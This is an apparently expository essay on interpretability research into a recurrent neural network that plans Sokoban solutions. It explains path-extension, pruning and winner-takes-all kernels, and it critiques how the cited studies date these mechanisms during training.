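If $w_{-1}$ is positive, square $x$ becomes active when its left neighbour is active, so the path spreads to the right. This is forward extension, because a box that moves right from square $x-1$ lands on $x$, and the kernel in effect extends the plan as if the box will keep going. If $w_{+1}$ is positive, square $x$ becomes active when its right neighbour is active, so the path spreads to the left. This is backward extension, because a box must reach square $x+1$ before it can be pushed right from there, and the simplest way for it to get there is a push to the right from $x$.

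A weight on the left of the kernel moves activity to the right because each weight multiplies the neighbour at its own position in the kernel, so a left weight brings in activity from the left neighbour. Mathematical convolution flips the kernel before applying it, but deep-learning software usually does not. The documentation for PyTorch's *Conv2d*, for example, defines the operation as cross-correlation.

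The two weights occupy different positions, so one kernel can hold both. An idealized kernel from a "right" channel to itself looks like this, with $f$ for forward extension, $b$ for backward extension and $s$ for a weight that sustains squares that are already active:

$$K_{\text{right}\to\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ f & s & b \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a "left" channel, $f$ and $b$ swap positions, and for "up" and "down" channels they lie above and below the centre. The architecture doesn't force $f$ and $b$ to be equal or to grow at the same time, so training could in principle produce either forward or backward extension without the other.

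Taufeeque and colleagues describe separate kernels for forward and backward extension in the trained network. Part of the reason may be that many channels are misaligned with the board. Suppose an aligned "right" channel feeds a second "right" channel that stores everything one position to the left, so the second channel's value at position $x$ represents square $x+1$. Extending a path forward to that square requires the first channel's value at $x$, which the central weight supplies. Extending a path backward to it requires the value at $x+2$, which lies outside a 3×3 kernel. This connection can therefore extend paths only forward, and a different connection must extend them backward.

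The ideal pattern is clearest in averages over many kernels. After correction for misalignment, many of the individual kernels between "down" channels had this pattern, but most did not. The network has several channels for every direction and four gates for each channel, so many kernels contribute to one extension and no single kernel has to match the pattern closely. An average can therefore describe their combined effect well even if it describes few of the individual kernels.

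Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the extension kernels form part of a learned transition model, the component of a conventional planning program that specifies which states can follow from which. The kernels encode the fact that a push moves a box to the adjacent square in the direction of the push. They don't guarantee that the push is possible, since the agent also has to be able to stand behind the box. The researchers say only that the kernels strongly bias the plan toward valid moves.

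### A box six squares from its target

A small example shows how much the network gains by growing paths from both ends. In a straight corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the agent must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6, so a complete plan has all six squares active in a "right" channel. We assume that the encoder activates only square 1, where the box starts, and square 6, next to the target. At each update, active squares keep their values and an inactive square takes 0.8 times the value of an active neighbour. The 0.8 is invented to show how a path fades with distance.

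| | Sq. 1 | Sq. 2 | Sq. 3 | Sq. 4 | Sq. 5 | Sq. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends, at the start | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| Both ends, 1 convolution | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Both ends, 2 convolutions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Forward only, 2 convolutions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Forward only, 5 convolutions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

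The forward and backward segments meet after two convolutions, while forward extension alone needs five. If each of the three layers extends a segment by one square, extending from both ends fits within one tick and extending forward alone takes two. In general, a straight route of $n$ squares takes $n-1$ convolutions to build from one end and about half as many from both.

A conventional search program gains much more from searching from both ends than the network does. With $b$ options at each of $d$ steps, a search from one end can examine on the order of $b^d$ positions, while two searches that meet in the middle examine on the order of $2b^{d/2}$. The network's kernels extend every segment on the board at once instead of listing positions one by one, so meeting in the middle only halves the time. It also makes the route stronger. In the example, the route's weakest square has a value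 of 0.64 instead of 0.33.

The trained network can be faster than this example, because its encoder reaches several squares ahead. The duplication of channels across layers also helps, since a path can advance once in each layer. In one 20×20 level, segments had already grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target in a picture labelled as the first tick of the second game step. (The accompanying text says that this took "the first four steps", but the label makes it four ticks.)

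### Turning corners

Most routes have corners, where the path has to pass from one channel to another. Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels that make this transfer "turn kernels" and those that continue the path in the same direction "linear kernels".

Consider the kernel from a "right" channel to an "up" channel. A box may arrive on a square from the left and then go up. The "up" channel at that square should therefore become active when the "right" channel is active at the square's left neighbour, which makes a forward turn. A box may also go up from a square and then move right from the square above. If a path growing back from a target has already reached that upper square in the "right" channel, the "up" channel should become active at the square below it, which makes a backward turn. The ideal kernel has a weight for each case:

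$$K_{\text{right}\to\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b' & 0 \\ f' & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The researchers found that forward and backward turns use the same turn kernel. The turn kernels also have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a path tends to continue straight for as long as it can. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' slides for a talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe paths as first extending straight in each direction, then turning near walls or near squares that belong to a perpendicular path.

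The sizes of the weights affect whether a plan continues straight or turns. For example, if the linear weight is 0.8 and the turn weight is 0.3, an active square with a value of 1 contributes 0.8 to the next square straight ahead and 0.3 to a turn. On open floor, the stronger straight continuation suppresses the turn. If a wall blocks the way ahead, a negative contribution cancels the 0.8, leaving only the turn. The network can therefore follow a corridor around a corner without a kernel that specifically recognizes corners.

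### Stopping, and erasing what is done

A linear kernel would extend a path forever if nothing opposed it. In the corridor example, the forward weight would soon activate the target square, and the backward weight would activate the square behind the box. Neither square belongs in the plan, because the box will stop on the first and was never on the second.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that negative contributions cancel this spillover at targets, walls and squares next to boxes. Some come directly from the encoder and others from hidden channels that mark fixed features such as targets. In their example, a "right" channel in the second layer receives a finished path from a "right" channel in the first. The extension kernels alone would carry the path too far at both ends, but the encoder and the first layer's target channels subtract enough there to stop it.

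The same kind of contribution removes moves from the plan once the agent has made them. Some filters in the kernels from the picture to the path channels respond to the agent, a box or a target with the opposite sign to the plan. When the agent or a box arrives on a new square, these filters cancel the part of the path it has just completed. The stopping mechanism keeps the remaining path from growing back over the squares already cleared.

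### Pruning a path that fails

A segment can also grow into a dead end. The network then has to remove it, or at least weaken it enough for another route to replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the extension kernels also do this, by spreading negative values along the path just as they spread positive ones.

When a segment grows forward from a box and reaches a wall, the wall creates a negative value at the segment's far end. The backward weight, which normally lengthens paths from targets, makes each square depend on the next one along the route, so it carries the negative value back toward the box and undoes the segment's growth. When a segment grows backward from a target and reaches a dead end, the dead end is at the start of the route, so the forward weight undoes the growth by carrying the negative value toward the target.

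Pruning needs no kernels of its own, so it could appear during training as soon as the network has both extension weights and negative values at obstacles. A network that extended paths in only one direction could not prune them this way, because it would have no weights to carry the negative values back.

The negative values at walls come from the output gate $o$, which becomes strongly negative there. The original gate of Guez and colleagues can't go below 0, so with that gate, negative values in the hidden state would have to come from the cell state.

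In one 20×20 level with one box and one target, a segment grows backward from the target until it reaches a junction, where it can continue up or turn left. A box would travel this route in the opposite direction, so the upward branch belongs to a "down" channel and the leftward branch to a "right" channel. The linear kernel is stronger than the turn kernel, so the segment continues up. It later meets a wall, turns into a "right" channel and meets a second wall. There, the output gate creates a negative value, which the forward weights carry back along the branch. This weakens the "down" activation at the junction, so the "right" activation there can grow, and the new branch eventually joins the segment that has grown from the box. Judging by the times in the slides, the correct route is in place about four game steps after the search reaches the second wall.

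To test this explanation, the researchers made the activations at the wall squares near the dead end positive by taking their absolute values. The path no longer retreated, and the network instead joined the two segments by a route straight through the wall.

They then ran a larger test on transitions from 512 levels, looking for moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value in the same path channel. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted the intervention as a success if the planned square no longer lost activation. It succeeded in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels (±5.0 points) and 48.9% for short-term channels (±3.3 points).

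Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, which also help choose between directions and contribute to heuristics that avoid unsolvable positions. They expect the success rate to rise if they filter out those cases, but they did not report doing so. The intervention also replaces the negative value with a positive one, which would support the planned square through the extension kernels even if the negative value had not caused the decline. Setting the neighbour to zero would have isolated the effect of removing the negative value. The 85.1% is therefore good evidence that neighbouring values control whether a path survives, and somewhat weaker evidence that negative values caused all of those declines.

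### Choosing one direction

Extending plans from both ends often produces several possible routes for the same box. Which route the network chooses depends on the winner-takes-all mechanism, in which the short-term channels for competing directions inhibit one another.

A numerical example, again with invented weights, shows how inhibition can turn a slight advantage into a clear choice. At the box's square, "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50. At each update, each channel keeps 1.2 times its own value and loses half of the other's. The pair becomes (0.47, 0.30), then (0.41, 0.13), and then (0.43, −0.06). "Right" has now fallen below zero, and "down" has begun to rise again. Without the inhibition, both values would grow.

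The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one starting downward and the other to the right. The two paths had similar activations at first, but over the next two game steps the slightly stronger "down" path became dominant and the other disappeared. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero, neither path suppressed the other and both stayed active. This shows that the connections between directions are necessary for the choice in that level. The experiment covers only one pair of directions, and the researchers infer from the similar weights that the other pairs work the same way.

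Once a box has a route, the network copies it into the agent-movement channels. These channels have their own linear kernels, and the paths they extend stop at squares that hold the agent or a box. The copying kernels also help select one route when a box could move down several parallel ones, because weights of opposite sign at the kernels' lower corners weaken the alternatives.

To extract the next move, some gates of the next-action channels isolate the activation at the agent's current square by subtracting box-movement channels from agent-movement channels. Another channel detects that square at the first tick of the game step, and the agent-movement channels for each direction inhibit the next-action channels for the other directions. By the second tick, the correct next-action channel is strongly active at the agent's square. The researchers found the forget gate to be important only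 for this accumulation of the next move.

### Why short routes usually win

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, the part of a planning program that scores possible plans. Stronger paths override weaker ones, and the extension kernels spread support or inhibition along each path. Shorter solutions earn more reward in training, but path strength doesn't reflect this, and the researchers found no measure of path length in the path channels.

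The researchers tested whether the network selects short routes or the routes that connect first. Shorter routes usually connect first because a path grows by one square per convolution. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by a 13-step route on the left or a 7-step route on the right. They wrote both paths into the network's starting hidden state, leaving the last two squares of each empty. Both paths reached the target, and the network selected the 13-step route. The longer path arrived with a higher activation because linear kernels had extended it, and it then suppressed the shorter one.

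When the researchers left three squares empty on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short route. The number of missing squares therefore mattered more than the total length. When the gaps were equal, the network chose the path whose signal was stronger on arrival. In ordinary play, both paths would start with no squares filled in, and the short one would usually finish first.

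The experiment uses one level and an artificial starting state, but it isolates the relevant difference well. It also means that the network needs no separate component to prefer short routes. Once it can extend paths and suppress competing ones, it will usually choose a short route because that route connects sooner. The critic does have to estimate the penalty for the remaining steps, and it may do this by counting the active squares in the path channels. The researchers think this explanation is likely but have not demonstrated it.

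### Larger boards and stronger weights

If local kernels build the plan, they should also work on boards larger than those used in training. The output head can't run on such boards because it expects a 10×10 grid. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the head with a 135-parameter logistic regression that predicts the next action from the last layer's hidden state. The regression's predictions matched the original head's 77.9% of the time. With the new head, the recurrent part of the network solved levels on grids two to three times the area of the training boards.

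The network failed on some larger levels that looked simple. It solved zig-zag corridor levels on boards up to 15×15 but failed on all the larger ones the researchers tried. It also solved the 20×20 level from the pruning experiment but not versions of it on 30×30 or 40×40 boards. On the 40×40 board, the paths faded after 10 to 15 squares, before the two ends could meet.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels, which carry hidden states into the gates, by 1.2 without further training. The adjusted network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the pruning level up to 40×40, and its paths stayed active over longer distances. On still larger levels, the paths faded again. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop that the network could not prune, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from one step to the next.

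The invented fading rate from the corridor example illustrates these results. If a path's strength is multiplied by 0.8 at each square, about 4% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the rate to 0.96, which leaves 54%. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises the rate to 1.12, so the path gets stronger with distance. The squashing functions in the real network would limit this growth, but a wrong path could still become too strong for negative values to remove.

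This adjustment strengthens inhibition and pruning as well as extension. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels gave worse results, perhaps because scaling the larger set keeps the different parts in better balance. Longer-lasting paths came with solved levels, which supports the view that fading paths cause the failures, but the experiment doesn't show that the extension kernels alone are responsible.

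### Other training runs and unexplained choices

The detailed account comes from one trained network. *Trained learned planners*, by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, lists it as the best of the five DRC(3,3) runs in *learned-planner*, FAR.AI's public collection of the trained models. The automatic labelling procedure found similar planning channels in the other four.

That procedure doesn't examine the kernels between channels, so two networks could both have "right" channels and still extend or select paths differently. Taufeeque and colleagues report that "most" of the networks show the winner-takes-all pattern in their weights, so at least one may lack a clear version of it. All five runs come from the same laboratory. The researchers say they are fairly confident that their account applies to any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, partly because separate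 groups have trained such networks and found similar abilities, but they say they can't prove it.

Some of the analysed network's behaviour remains unexplained, including when the agent switches between boxes and why it takes some routes. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can make the network choose a different plan even when the change doesn't affect which plan is best. The winner-takes-all mechanism could explain how a tiny difference grows into a different choice, but not why an irrelevant detail creates that difference.

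Behaviour and probes alone did not let Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues rule out that the network used heuristics that cover several steps. The extension and pruning kernels now make it unlikely that such heuristics explain all of the network's planning. Some may still operate alongside the path-building mechanism, perhaps in the 21 channels that nobody has been able to label or in the kernels that don't fit the ideal pattern.

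## What the weights look like at successive training checkpoints

The kernels described so far come from a network at the end of training, after two billion steps. In an appendix to the conference version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how strongly the box-movement channels supported or suppressed one another at earlier checkpoints of the FAR.AI network. This appears to be the only published timeline of the mechanism's weights. The first sign of the winner-takes-all pattern appears within the first 1% of training, but the measurements don't show whether the network learned to extend paths before it learned to choose between them, or whether it learned forward extension before backward extension.

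### Two averages and an index

The timeline rests on two averages. Self-connection strength, $s$, is the average weight between box-movement channels for the same direction, such as two "right" channels. Cross-inhibition strength, $c$, is the average weight between channels for different directions, such as "right" and "down". In a winner-takes-all arrangement each direction supports itself and suppresses its rivals, so $s$ should be positive and $c$ negative. The researchers combined the two into an index:

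$$\text{index} = \frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

It runs from −1 to +1. A value of 0 means channels support their rivals as much as they support their own direction, and −1 means the pattern is reversed.

The table shows what they found. The update counts are calculated from the 5,120 game steps that the FAR.AI run used per weight update.

| Training steps | Weight updates so far | State of the averages |
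|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 million | up to about 1,950 | Both near zero |
| 10 to 19 million | about 1,950 to 3,700 | Transition toward the winner-takes-all pattern |
| 19 million | about 3,700 | Index reaches +1 |
| After 19 million | up to 391,200 | $s$ grows to about 0.5 and $c$ to about 0.2 in size |

The index reached its maximum after 0.95% of the run. The learning rate had fallen by less than 1% by then, so the schedule can't explain the timing. Step size probably can't explain why the index changed so little in the first 10 million steps either. The run used Adam, an optimizer that moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update. At 0.0004 per update, a weight could have moved by nearly 0.8 in that time if every update had pushed it the same way. Either the early training signal did little to push these weights consistently in one direction, or the changes cancelled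 out in the average.

The two averages may be near zero because positive and negative weights cancel, even if the individual weights are not near zero. Training starts from random weights, which mostly cancel when averaged. The quiet phase therefore shows that the connections had not yet formed a common pattern that these two averages could detect, but the connections may still have been active.

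### What an index of +1 can date

The index has an awkward property for a timeline. Whenever $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, the numerator and the denominator are the same number, so the index is exactly +1 whatever the size of the weights. Some invented pairs make this clear, along with one that matches the strengths late in training:

| Self-connection $s$ | Cross-connection $c$ | Index |
|---|---|---|
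| 0.01 | −0.004 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

The index is $(0.01 + 0.004)/(0.01 + 0.004) = 1$ in the first row and $(0.5 + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.2) = 1$ in the second, although the weights in the second row are fifty times larger. The third row has no inhibition.

The difference in size greatly affects what the network can do. If a gate that ranges from 0 to 1 is at 0.5, and a rival channel with an activation of 1 acts on it through a single weight of −0.2, the gate falls to about 0.45. A weight of −0.004 lowers it only to 0.499, which would hardly affect any choice between two paths. The real network has several channels per direction and four gates per channel, so the combined effects are larger, but their ratio is about the same.

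Very small averages could also have the right signs by luck. According to the published channel list, the network has 13 short-term box-movement channels. Given how the layers connect, 32 direct links join channels for the same direction and 82 join channels for different directions. Each link has a kernel for each of the four gates, which makes 128 same-direction kernels and 328 cross-direction ones. If we took one random weight from each kernel, with a typical size of 0.1, the two averages would typically be about 0.009 and 0.006 away from zero by chance alone, close to the values in the table's first row. If the signs of the two averages were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of untrained networks would have an index of +1.

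The result is unlikely to be luck, because the averages later grew to 0.5 and −0.2, which are far too large to be left over from the random starting weights and have the same signs as the averages at 19 million steps. The pattern therefore probably began at 19 million steps. That date marks only a change of sign, however, and the mechanism could have reached full strength much later. The two separate averages are more useful than the index for dating full strength, because they preserve the size of the weights. The gap $s - c$ ends at about 0.7, and the checkpoint at which it passed half of that would be a better date for a working mechanism.

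A single average also hides differences between directions. Four directions give twelve ordered pairs of rivals. If eleven pairs had an average weight of −0.03 and the remaining pair had +0.2, the overall average would still be about −0.01 and the index +1, even though one direction was reinforcing a rival. Taufeeque and colleagues report that in the finished network, "down" supports itself more strongly than "right" does, which breaks ties between equally good routes. The timeline doesn't show when that bias appeared.

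### The claim of distinct phases

Taufeeque and colleagues write that the plan extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerge in distinct phases. This would be direct evidence for development in stages if it means that one set formed before the other, but the reported measures don't show this. They cover only the winner-takes-all structure, with no separate curve for forward extension, backward extension or turns.

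Self-connection strength is only a stand-in for extension, since paths also lengthen through kernels between channels for the same direction. If it is used that way, extension and selection appear to start in the same window, because both averages stay near zero until 10 million steps and take on their final signs by 19 million. This fits the two forming together better than it fits the claim that they form in stages.

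The sentence may make only the weaker claim that the kernels as a group pass through a quiet phase, a transition and a period of growth. The data fit that reading well, at least for the winner-takes-all weights, but it does not specify which part came first.

### Why the averages may mix several mechanisms

Same-direction kernels sustain paths and extend them in both directions, while cross-direction kernels start turns and suppress competing paths. The two averages therefore measure different things depending on which positions they include.

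The caption to the main winner-takes-all diagram describes an average over all four gates and both sources of recurrent input (the layer's own earlier state and the layer before it), but doesn't specify the positions. FAR AI's guide to its analysis code, which predates the paper, covers scripts for behaviour, probes and sparse autoencoders but lists none for these averages. What follows is therefore inferred from the structure of the kernels.

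If the average covers only the weight that links a square to itself, then $s$ measures how well a channel sustains an active square, and $c$ measures how strongly rival channels suppress each other there. Together they would measure only the winner-takes-all mechanism, not extension.

If the average covers all nine positions, a rising $s$ could reflect growth in forward extension, backward extension, or both. For example, a "right" kernel with a sustaining weight of 0.6, an extension weight of 0.9, and zeros elsewhere has an average of 0.17 whether the 0.9 is on the left, where it extends paths forward, or on the right, where it extends them backward. The average is also 0.17 if the 0.9 is split into 0.45 on each side.

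Averaging is a worse problem for cross-direction kernels, because they combine negative weights for suppression with positive weights for turns. With a suppressing weight of −0.9 and no turns, the nine-position average is −0.1. Adding two turn weights of 0.3 brings it to −0.03. With turn weights of 0.5, the average becomes slightly positive and the index drops from +1 to about 0.88 if $s$ stays at 0.17, even though the suppressing weight at the square itself is still −0.9. Under this kind of averaging, the transition between 10 and 19 million steps might partly reflect a changing balance between turning and suppression.

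The reported strengths make the nine-position version somewhat less likely. To average 0.5 over nine positions, the weights would have to add up to 4.5, or about 1.5 each if only the three in the direction of travel contributed. The researchers plotted individual kernels on a scale from −2 to 2, and most didn't have the ideal pattern. An average over one or a few positions would reach 0.5 much more easily.

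Two other details affect the averages. According to the published notes, two of the three short-term "down" channels mark paths with negative values, while the third uses positive ones. All else being equal, a supportive connection between channels of opposite polarity needs a negative weight, which a raw average would count as inhibition. The researchers presumably corrected for this, since the pattern in the finished network is so clear. The four gates also count equally in the published average for the finished network, although the network hardly depends on its forget gate, so a quarter of that average comes from weights that matter little in most situations.

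### Early channels with late labels

To compute the averages at every checkpoint, the researchers labeled each channel with the direction it represented in the finished network. But at 5 million steps, a channel that later represented rightward pushes may have represented something else, or nothing in particular.

This makes the timeline more reliable for showing that a mechanism was present than that it was absent. If the channels that end up as "right" and "down" already suppress each other at 19 million steps, some of the final wiring was in place by then. But the network might have had a similar arrangement at 8 million steps even if those channels don't suppress each other yet, because other channels could have held the role and later lost it. The final set of channels therefore began to take shape at 10 million steps, but the mechanism itself may have appeared earlier.

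Relabelling the channels at each checkpoint would help, and the researchers could use the automatic procedure they applied to the other training runs. It would work less well early in training because it relies on the agent's future moves, which are almost random at that stage. Few channels could pass the 0.95 threshold then, even if the wiring had partly formed. A graph of every channel's score over training would be more informative than a list of the channels that pass.

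The timeline also appears to cover only one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed the other four runs only as finished networks. They averaged the extension kernels separately for forward and backward extension and found both in every network. When they looked for the winner-takes-all pattern in these networks, they counted cross-connections that are "negative or weaker", which is a looser standard than an index of +1 because a weak positive cross-connection would satisfy it. This is decent evidence that different runs end with similar connection patterns, but there is as yet no evidence that the patterns form at the same time or in the same order.

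The researchers also did not disable any of these connections at an early checkpoint. Repeating the cut between the "down" and "right" channels at 19 million steps would show whether the early weight pattern already had any effect. If both paths stayed active with or without the kernels, the kernel weights would have had the right signs before the mechanism worked.

The closest behavioural evidence comes from Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who found that the FAR.AI network benefited strongly from thinking steps by 70 million training steps. That benefit could have begun well before then, so if selection formed at 19 million steps, any delay before planning became useful was at most about 50 million steps.

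### Separating forward from backward extension

A better timeline would measure each job of the kernels on its own. For two channels $A$ and $B$ that both represent direction $d$, let $W_{AB}(\delta)$ be the weight through which $A$'s value at displacement $\delta$ affects $B$. Let $u_d$ be one step in direction $d$. Because many channels are misaligned with the board, let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the corrections that turn a stored position into the square it represents. Finally, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be +1 for channels that mark paths with positive values and −1 for those that use negative ones. Three averages over all such pairs of channels then give the strength of forward extension, sustaining and backward extension:

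$$
\begin{aligned}
F_d &= \big\langle p_A\,p_B\,W_{AB}(r_B - r_A - u_d)\big\rangle \\
S_d &= \big\langle p_A\,p_B\,W_{AB}(r_B - r_A)\big\rangle \\
B_d &= \big\langle p_A\,p_B\,W_{AB}(r_B - r_A + u_d)\big\rangle
\end{aligned}
$$

For two aligned "right" channels, $F_d$ is the weight on the left of the kernel and $B_d$ is the weight on the right. The average excludes pairs whose kernels don't reach the required position. The same approach works for a connection from direction $a$ to direction $b$, where forward turns use the weight at displacement $-u_a$, backward turns use the weight at $+u_b$, and suppression uses the weight at zero displacement, all with the same correction for misalignment.

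Graphs of these quantities over training would distinguish learning histories that the existing index can't. If $F_d$ approached its final size while $B_d$ was still near zero, forward extension came first. If suppression appeared while both were near zero, the network developed a way to choose between directions before it could build long paths. Most of this analysis already exists, because separate forward and backward averages are available for the finished networks. It would need to be run on earlier checkpoints, preferably with each gate plotted separately.

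The weights alone wouldn't show when extension began to work, because their effect depends on the state of the gates. One could test for extension directly at each checkpoint by writing a short path segment into a "right" channel, running the network for a tick, and comparing the result with a run on the same board without the segment. New activity to the right of the segment would indicate forward extension, and new activity to the left would indicate backward extension. The comparison would remove most of the encoder's contribution to both runs.

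Removing only the forward or only the backward weights and counting solved levels would give a less clear result. Those weights are also used for pruning, so losing either function could lower the solve rate.

FAR AI's public collection includes checkpoints for all five runs, and the public code can load a checkpoint from its folder name. Five runs allow a modest test of whether forward or backward extension develops first. If each were equally likely to come first in any run, the same one would come first in all five only one time in sixteen. How precisely the order can be determined depends on how many checkpoints fall between 10 and 19 million steps, where most of the interesting change seems to happen.

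Follow-up work in 2026 has studied other questions. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents with different numbers of layers and uses the probes of Bush and colleagues to study how plans develop across game steps in two trained networks. In Du and Chung's experiment, the research agents received a single trained checkpoint, so they had no earlier weights to compare it with.

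## When decodable plans appear during training

The weight averages follow a fixed set of channels, so they can miss a plan that an early network stored in other channels. Linear probes avoid this problem because researchers can train new ones at each checkpoint to find whichever activations carry the plan at that time. Bush and colleagues did this for the Cambridge network and found that, early in training, it had decodable plans and could improve them with extra computation. Their results don't settle much about the order in which the parts formed.

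### New probes at every checkpoint

The researchers saved a checkpoint every million game steps for the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step run. They ran each checkpoint's agent on 1,000 training levels and 500 validation levels, labelled the squares with $C_A$ and $C_B$ according to what that agent went on to do, and trained new 1×1 probes on each layer's cell state. Probes from the finished network would have been unreliable on a checkpoint at 5 million steps, because both the activations and the agent's behaviour changed a great deal afterwards.

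Bush and colleagues plot macro F1 against training time for each concept and layer, and conclude that the representations largely emerge at the start of training. They don't give a specific time for the rise in F1. They don't report that $C_A$ or $C_B$ rose first, or that one layer was ahead of the others.

The scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat lower than those of the finished network, which reach about 0.85 for $C_A$ and 0.87 for $C_B$ in the third layer. The researchers infer that the representations kept improving slightly, but some of the gap may come from the probes. The finished network's probes learned from 3,000 episodes containing about 106,600 positions, while the checkpoint probes learned from 1,000 episodes. If those episodes were about as long, the checkpoint probes had a third as much data. Every probe went through its data ten times in batches of 16, so the checkpoint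 probes would also have had about 22,000 updates instead of 67,000. That is probably enough for a classifier with 160 parameters, but even slight undertraining could account for some of such a small gap. Retraining the finished network's probes on 1,000 episodes would show whether it does.

It is also unclear how high a score must be to indicate a plan. A probe that always predicts "never" has a macro F1 of just under 0.2, because it scores nearly 1 on one label and 0 on the other four. A checkpoint can beat that without planning. Even with random weights, the network's kernels mix information from neighbouring squares, so the activations at one square already reflect the walls and boxes around it. With the finished agent's labels, a 3×3 probe on the raw board scored about 0.5 for both concepts. An early checkpoint with a score of 0.5 might therefore represent little more than each square's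 surroundings. The researchers describe no raw-board baseline for the individual checkpoints, which would have shown when the network's activations began to predict the labels better than the board alone.

### Improving a plan during thinking steps

A network could work out a rough route in one pass and simply keep it. To test whether the checkpoints did more than this, Bush and colleagues repeated the thinking-step test they had run on the finished network. They used each checkpoint's own probes to decode the plan during the fifteen ticks, and calculated

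$$\Delta F_1 = F_1(\text{tick } 15) - F_1(\text{tick } 1).$$

The labels for both scores come from what the agent did once it could move. If the network only holds a plan, the difference between the scores should be close to zero. If it extends or corrects the plan as it computes, the later plan should match the agent's behaviour better.

The researchers found that this ability also appeared early in training. They report no interval in which plans were decodable but did not improve. Such an interval would have been good evidence that the network learns in stages, first to predict routes in one pass and later to revise them. The measure could hardly have shown plans improving before they were decodable, because a gain of 0.3 requires a score of at least 0.3 at the fifteenth tick.

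Measuring $\Delta F_1$ from the first tick complicates the result. At the start of an episode, the network has no stored state from earlier steps, and DRC(3,3) normally runs three ticks before it moves. A network that made no use of thinking steps could still have a positive $\Delta F_1$ because its ordinary computation was incomplete at the first tick. The researchers also trained the probes on activations from the third tick of each game step, and first-tick activations may differ from these. Measuring from the third tick to the fifteenth would isolate the effect of the extra time.

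The first checkpoint with a clear gain is more informative than the checkpoint with the largest gain, because a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean better planning. Suppose an early network improves its score from 0.30 to 0.60 while a later one improves from 0.60 to 0.80. The later network gains less but has the better plan both before and after improving.

### The link with solving more levels

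At each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent failed when it acted immediately but solved after five thinking steps. Checkpoints with higher probe scores had more of these levels, for both concepts and in all three layers. Checkpoints with a larger $\Delta F_1$ also tended to have more. The researchers conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra computation only once its third-layer representations of $C_A$ and $C_B$ are sufficiently formed.

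The scatter plots show probe performance against the percentage of extra levels, with one point per checkpoint, so neither axis shows training time. The two quantities were high at the same checkpoints, but this would be true of almost any two abilities that improve during training. The fifty points also come from a single run, in which each checkpoint keeps most of its weights from the one before.

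The shape of the plot might seem to reveal the order. If the probe score increased for a while before the number of extra levels did, it would be natural to infer that the representation formed first. But a single improving mechanism could produce the same shape. Suppose a route has six pushes, the network gets each one right with probability $p$, and the agent needs all six to solve the level. If the errors are independent, the chance of a complete route is $p^6$:

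| Chance that each push is right | Chance that all six are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 53% |

The accuracy of individual pushes improves steadily, while complete routes improve mostly at the end, so solving levels would look like a later stage even though nothing new had formed. To establish that the representation came first, researchers would need to plot both quantities against training time, then change the plans at early checkpoints and see whether the agent followed them. Bush and colleagues intervened this way only on fully trained networks.

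The count of extra levels also overstates the benefit of thinking, because it includes the levels that the agent gains but not those it loses. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured a net gain of 4.7 points for the finished FAR.AI network, whereas counting only the gains would give 6.9. The difference could be worse for a weak agent. If five thinking steps merely disturbed its behaviour, so that it solved 40 new levels and failed 40 that it had solved without them, the count would be 40 even though there was no net benefit.

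*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* provides a second behavioural timeline, from the FAR.AI run, by comparing success rates with eight thinking steps and with none at points throughout training. The benefit of the thinking steps rose in the first 70 million steps of training and grew a little more until 200 million. It then remained stable on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The study has no probe scores for these checkpoints, so it supports the claim that the benefit appears early, but not that it is linked to decodable plans.

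The decline on medium levels may not mean that the network planned less. The finished FAR.AI agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, and its decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at other times (by 0.96 F1 points per step instead of 0.60). When the researchers forced it to take six thinking steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. An agent that has learned to take extra time when it needs it would gain less from forced thinking steps. The researchers similarly speculate that the benefit declined because the network developed better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. If so, the benefit from thinking steps is a reasonable sign that planning has appeared, but a poor measure of how much the network plans later.

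### Labels that change with the agent

Most studies of what a network represents use labels that depend only on the input, such as whether a chess position contains a check. Bush and colleagues define their concepts differently. Leaving out the earlier moves in the episode, the label for square $(i,j)$ on board $x$ is

$$C(x, (i,j), \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The weights determine how the agent will behave, and so which squares it and the boxes will cross. Each checkpoint therefore has its own correct answers, even for the same board. A higher probe score could mean that the network represents its future moves better, that its moves have become easier to predict, or both.

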